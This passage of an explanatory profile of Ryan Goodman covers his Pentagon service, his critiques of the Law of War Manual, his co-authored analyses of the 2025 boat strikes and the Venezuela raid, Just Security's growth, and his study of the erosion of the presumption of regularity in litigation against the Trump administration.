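Almost nothing is known about what he advised. Heller, his opponent two years earlier, congratulated him in Opinio Juris' *Ryan Goodman to Work at DoD for One Year* but regretted that the public would probably never learn how he spent the time. Heller also worried that what academics argue in government usually stays secret, which makes it hard for readers to judge what they later write on the same subjects, but he trusted Goodman not to argue one thing in office and another in print. A commenter replied that a government lawyer has a client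 and may have to apply a definition he would reject as a scholar.

There is no public evidence that Goodman changed any particular policy at the Pentagon, or that he worked on the May 2016 update to its Law of War Manual, though he was probably still there at the time. The Pentagon had issued the manual, a long guide for its lawyers and commanders, in June 2015.

### Civilian deaths and the Law of War Manual

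After he returned to NYU, Goodman wrote about two parts of his old department's work, the counting of civilian casualties and the manual. He took up the first in *The New York Times* in 2018, when the Pentagon's figures were already in serious doubt. In 2017 the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal had visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq and found that about one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate that the American-led coalition acknowledged. Such errors matter legally as well as historically, because an attack is illegal if commanders expect it to do too much harm to civilians relative to the military advantage they hope to gain. Commanders who undercount past deaths will probably expect too few the next time.

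Goodman has also criticized the manual, and the Reiss Center has published a collection on how to improve it. One of the main disputes was over people whose status is uncertain. Additional Protocol I requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The 2015 manual said that customary law contained no such presumption. That position seemed to leave American forces freer to attack people they could not identify.

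The Pentagon has revised the manual several times. The 2016 changes gave journalists clearer protection and dealt with how commanders should count human shields when they weigh the harm of an attack. The July 2023 revision went furthest, telling commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information they have indicates a military target. That addressed much of the criticism, though "indicates" still leaves room for argument about how sure an officer must be. Members of Congress and many other lawyers had also pressed for the change, so Goodman deserves at most part of the credit.

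### The boat strikes, Venezuela and Iran

In September 2025 the United States began destroying boats in the Caribbean that it said were carrying drugs, and later extended the attacks to the eastern Pacific. By early December it had reportedly killed 83 people in 21 strikes. The administration told Congress that it was in a "non-international armed conflict" with cartels it had designated as terrorist organizations, and it called the people on the boats unlawful combatants. It also said it was defending Americans from drugs that kill tens of thousands of them a year. The Supreme Court had applied the same category of conflict to al Qaeda in *Hamdan*, but the administration was now using it to claim the power to kill.

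Goodman co-wrote his main articles on the strikes, so it is hard to say which arguments are his. The notes to *Murder on the High Seas Part V* (2026) and to earlier episodes of Just Security's podcast list several that he wrote with Tess Bridgeman, his co-editor-in-chief, and with Schmitt. Bridgeman and other lawyers present the "Murder on the High Seas" series. Goodman does not speak in any of its five episodes, and the series title should not be taken as his.

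The three authors rejected the administration's premise. An armed conflict with a non-state group exists only if the group is organized and the two sides are engaged in sustained fighting. Drug smuggling is a crime, and drugs can kill, but selling them is not fighting. If there is no armed conflict, the law of armed conflict does not apply, and human rights law and criminal law allow officers to kill only to stop an imminent threat to life. The killings would then be unlawful whether or not the boats carried drugs.

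Goodman and his co-authors also argued that one attack would be illegal even if the administration were right about the war. On September 2, after a first strike had wrecked a boat, a second killed two survivors. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting, and they wrote in a December 1 article that soldiers must refuse an order to make such an attack. The White House said that the admiral in charge had acted lawfully to destroy the boat and end the threat. Defenders of the strike suggested that the men might still have recovered the cargo or called for help. That defense is weak if the men were clinging to wreckage. Schmitt and Goodman had disagreed in 2013 about attacking fighters who could still fight, but they had never disagreed about people who plainly could not fight.

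On January 3, 2026, American forces entered Venezuela and seized its president, Nicolás Maduro, whom US prosecutors had charged with drug offenses. The administration described the raid as a law enforcement operation with military support and said that the president had constitutional authority to order it. Schmitt, Goodman and Bridgeman published an analysis the next day. They argued that the operation violated the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, because an American indictment gives the United States no right to send troops into another country and drug trafficking is not an armed attack that would justify self-defense. Even if the president had authority under the US Constitution, that would not make the operation legal under international law.

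Goodman's own position on the Iran war is less clear. In September 2026 he hosted a podcast in which Tom Dannenbaum, Margaret Donovan and Todd Huntley discussed whether American forces had broken the law of armed conflict there, but he does not necessarily share his guests' conclusions. The U.S. government's best-known legal argument on Iran concerns its reason for using force. After bombing Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, it told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defense with Israel. That argument would not excuse an unlawful attack on civilians once the fighting had begun.

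## What has he built and published at Just Security?

Just Security began as a blog about US national security law, and Goodman now publishes much of his writing on war there. He launched it on September 23, 2013, with Steve Vladeck, who then taught law at American University. Edward Snowden had exposed the National Security Agency's mass collection of phone records that June, and the launch event on September 25 was a discussion of leaks and the press.

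According to NYU Law's *New blog Just Security to launch, led by Ryan Goodman*, the founders were writing mainly for government officials, legislators, foreign policy experts and journalists. Goodman wanted leading lawyers to respond quickly to problems officials were facing. Law reviews are too slow for this, since they often take a year to publish an article.

Goodman and Vladeck had recruited 21 other editors, who did not all agree about national security. Harold Koh had defended President Obama's drone strikes as the State Department's chief lawyer, while Jameel Jaffer and Hina Shamsi of the American Civil Liberties Union had challenged them in court. The founders also planned formal debates. One began on launch day, when Jennifer Granick and Orin Kerr argued over phone records and the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches. In their opening post, the founders promised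 another on the law of war, which would include Jinks and Geoffrey Corn, a former Army lawyer and a critic of Goodman's views on capturing enemy fighters.

Just Security had an obvious rival in Lawfare, which Benjamin Wittes and two law professors had started in 2010. Wittes (2013), in *Lawfare Podcast Episode #42*, gave the new site "the warmest of welcomes" and interviewed both of its founders. Vladeck had written for Lawfare for nearly two years and meant to continue, and in *Lawfare and Just Security* (2013) he joked about readers who might think he had joined one of the rival gangs in *West Side Story*. He thought both sites existed to raise the level of debate.

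Vladeck has since given up the editorship, which Goodman now shares with Tess Bridgeman, a National Security Council lawyer under Obama. It is unclear when either change took place. It is also unclear who pays for the site. The Reiss Center on Law and Security houses it and readers can donate, but the center's page about it, *Just Security*, doesn't list its funders, which makes it harder for readers to judge the editorial independence that the center describes.

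### Wider coverage and the lawsuit tracker

In 2013 the founders defined their subject as US national security law and policy. The site now also covers elections, immigration, climate change and racial justice. Its coverage broadened partly because President Trump's second administration has used national security powers in domestic disputes, such as those over deportation. Goodman's interests moved toward democracy and the courts in the same years.

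The site's litigation tracker lists court challenges to the administration's actions since January 20, 2025. Just Security's announcement, *New and Improved Litigation Tracker*, describes a redesign that lets readers sort cases by status, for example to see which policies judges have blocked and which cases are on appeal. The tracker listed 306 cases in mid-2025. Just Security leaves out lawsuits that the administration itself files and does not count an appeal as a new case. It also counts the more than 100 lawsuits over foreign students' visa registrations as one case. The total is therefore useful for following disputes over policy, but it understates how many people have sued.

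### The presumption of regularity

When someone sues the government, judges usually presume that officials did their jobs properly and gave their real reasons, a benefit private parties don't get. A challenger can overcome this presumption of regularity with clear evidence, but the presumption also makes that evidence hard to get. Courts normally judge an agency's decision on the reasons and documents the agency supplies, and they let a challenger demand more only after a strong showing of bad faith.

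There are practical reasons for this. Rozenshtein (2025), in *What Happens When Courts Can’t Trust the Executive Branch?*, points out that judges have few staff and cannot investigate the motives behind every government action. The presumption also keeps them out of political fights they might lose.

In Just Security's *What the Presumption of Regularity’s Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action*, Jordan Ascher describes a case over mass layoffs at the Education Department in which the presumption of regularity failed. The government claimed it wanted to make the department more efficient, but officials had publicly said they wanted to close it. The court noticed the mismatch and ordered the department to hand over more evidence of its reasons.

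In September 2025, Goodman and a team that included NYU students published a study of such cases, which they have updated several times. Goodman, Watt and colleagues (2026), in *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation*, argue that the administration's conduct justifies judges in withdrawing the presumption's full protection. They sort the cases into three categories:

- concerns that the government was not complying with court orders;
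- distrust of information that the government gave to judges;
- findings that an agency's decision was "arbitrary and capricious", which usually means that the agency did not explain it reasonably.

They count only conduct that came to a court's attention and leave out some judges' complaints about prosecutors. They do not explain in their notes on method how they searched for cases or settled doubtful ones. They also take no position on how much courts should trust an ordinary administration.

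The study's first case is *J.G.G. v. Trump*. In March 2025 the administration used the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 wartime law, to send Venezuelans it accused of gang membership to El Salvador. On March 15 Judge James Boasberg ordered the administration to stop the transfers and bring back any planes whose passengers had not yet got off. The planes did not turn back. El Salvador's president posted "Oopsie… Too late", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio reposted it. A month later Boasberg found probable cause to hold officials in criminal contempt and cited the repost as evidence that they had deliberately defied him.

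Before Boasberg's contempt ruling, the Supreme Court had voted five to four to throw out the order against the deportations, ruling that the prisoners should have brought individual cases in the districts where the government was holding them. In August a divided appeals panel threw out the contempt ruling. The full appeals court declined to rehear the matter in November, but six of its eleven judges suggested that the panel had been wrong, and Boasberg said he would continue his inquiry.

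The case is good evidence that the government ignored an order, because even a mistaken order binds the parties until a court lifts it. It is weaker evidence that officials committed a crime, which no court had found by then. The study counts it as one case of noncompliance, just as it counts a case in which an agency missed deadlines.

The November 2025 edition listed 26 cases of noncompliance, more than 60 of distrust and 68 of arbitrary and capricious decisions. The fourth edition, published in March 2026, listed 90 cases of distrust. Just Security has since published a fifth edition, so the March figure is probably too low.

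The total number of distrust cases is cumulative and can hardly fall, so its rise from 60 to 90 doesn't by itself show that a crisis was speeding up. Judges produced about six cases a month in the administration's first ten months and about the same in the next four.

According to the Reiss Center on Law and Security, *60 Minutes* featured the study in the fall of 2025 and Senator Sheldon Whitehouse discussed it at a Judiciary Committee hearing. In the *Nation* article *Why Does the Supreme Court Treat Trump Like a “Regular” President?*, Mystal (2026) used the November figure to contrast skeptical trial judges with a trusting Supreme Court.

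Its influence on judges is harder to see, because they can quote one another without citing it. In August 2025 Judge Paul Friedman wrote that the president "may have forfeited the right" to the presumption, a line that Goodman and his co-authors feature prominently. A federal court in Ohio used the same words in July 2026.

### What the count can show

The study covers only the period since January 2025. Goodman and his co-authors did not make the same count for earlier administrations, which judges also doubted. In Trump's first term, several courts refused to accept his security reasons for banning travelers from several Muslim-majority countries. One judge insisted on reading the full Mueller report himself because he doubted the attorney general's candor. Without a comparable count, readers can't tell how far 90 cases of distrust exceeds the usual number.

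The number of lawsuits also matters, because more lawsuits give judges more occasions to complain. *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, put the number at more than 700 by May 2026. Judges may also have become quicker to complain. Liam O'Grady, a former federal judge, told the AP that declining trust was making judges "more aggressive in accusing the government of bad faith". Goodman and Jinks had made a similar objection to Hathaway's study of treaties.

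Lawyers' memories are the closest thing to a baseline. Scholars and former judges told the AP that they could recall at most a few violations of court orders during the full term of any other recent administration, including Trump's first. The AP found violations in 31 lawsuits in the second administration's first 15 months, as well as more than 250 in individual immigration cases. Memories are less reliable than a count, but former judges would probably remember if open defiance had been common. Goodman told the AP that the courts' experience was "qualitatively completely different from anything that's preceded it", and he is probably right about noncompliance.

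The evidence is less clear for distrust. Courts have never agreed on exactly what the presumption covers, and Gavoor and Platt call it an "imprecise principle" that judges apply in varying ways in *In Search of the Presumption of Regularity*. ProPublica reviewed hundreds of cases in which judges had criticized Justice Department lawyers and found just over 40 that explicitly mentioned the presumption. This is consistent with the study's total of 90, since a judge can disbelieve the government without naming the doctrine, but it shows how much the total depends on what the researchers count.

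The arbitrary and capricious cases are the weakest evidence of dishonesty, because every administration loses some of them and an honest agency can explain its decisions badly.

Judges' politics probably explain part of the pattern, but not all of it. About half of ProPublica's cases came from a group of districts, including Washington, Maryland and Virginia, where Democratic nominees often hear the challenges. But Dabney Friedrich, a Trump appointee, appears three times in the study's list of arbitrary and capricious decisions. Another Trump appointee, Mary McElroy, wrote in 2026, in a dispute over a hospital's records, that the Justice Department had "proven unworthy of this trust."

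The Justice Department says its lawyers act with integrity, and the White House says that higher courts have overturned unlawful rulings. Will Chamberlain of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, told the AP that the administration was "generally complying, appealing and winning". He has a point about winning, because in 15 of the 31 lawsuits the AP counted, a higher court allowed the underlying policy, limited the judge's response to the violation, or both.

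But winning an appeal does not excuse the government for disobeying a court order before it was overturned, and the win may have nothing to do with whether the government told the truth. In one immigration case, the government's filings attributed a 2009 marijuana conviction to a man who would have been four years old at the time.

Some judges and lawyers think their colleagues have gone too far. Dissenting in a September 2025 deportation case, Judge Andrew Oldham complained of a "presumption of irregularity", according to Rubin (2025), in *Trump's Justice Department Lose Credibility With Some Federal Judges*. Andrew Mergen, who spent three decades at the Justice Department, argues for protecting the doctrine in Harvard Gazette's *Voice of DOJ experience makes case for ‘deference doctrine’* (2025). Reason's *Courts say the Trump administration is shredding the 'presumption of regularity'*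 (2026) makes the opposite criticism, that the government never deserved extra trust.

### Trump v. Cook

President Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, saying she had lied on a mortgage application. By law, he needed cause to remove her. Solicitor General John Sauer, the government's top advocate, asked the Supreme Court to presume that the president's reason was genuine.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority in 2026, took a more skeptical approach. He wanted judges to ask whether the alleged misconduct made a governor unfit or was a way to get a "more congenial" replacement. He wrote that judges need not show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free", a line from his own 2019 opinion rejecting the first Trump administration's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census.

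That August, Goodman and Jake Morganstein-Foley welcomed the decision in Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court’s Rejection of the “Presumption of Regularity”*. They argued that Roberts had now treated a president with the same suspicion as the agency in the census case. They acknowledged that the Court may instead have set a demanding standard of cause because of the Federal Reserve's special history, without approving of inquiries into a president's motives.

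They reject that reading partly because of what the decision's opponents said. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that precedent required the Court to presume the president's reasons valid. Adrian Vermeule, a conservative law professor, criticized the majority for endorsing "pretext review" of the presidency. These criticisms are helpful evidence, but opponents of a ruling often exaggerate how far it goes.

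Ascher was more cautious on the same site the next day, writing that the Court had not explicitly addressed the presumption since Trump returned to office and had consistently granted the administration temporary relief while lawsuits continued. Goodman is probably right that *Cook* will help people who challenge a president's stated reasons. But "rejection" is too strong for an opinion about when a president may fire a Federal Reserve governor.

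### Artificial intelligence

Just Security keeps an archive of its articles on artificial intelligence, and some recent ones concern Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) assessed American AI regulation after the government directed a halt to foreign use of two of the company's models.

Another article covered Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The company had refused to let the military use its technology for "all lawful purposes" because it wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, which Rosen (2026), of Oxford University, called an unprecedented move against an American company. Tuli (2026) argued in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* that courts should distinguish real national security judgments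 from pretexts. Anthropic lost its challenge to the designation that September, as Croxton (2026) reported in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*.

Tuli's argument resembles Goodman's about the presumption of regularity, but Goodman does not necessarily agree with what he publishes as an editor. He appears to have written little or nothing about AI himself, and he has no well-known position on military AI or the Anthropic dispute.
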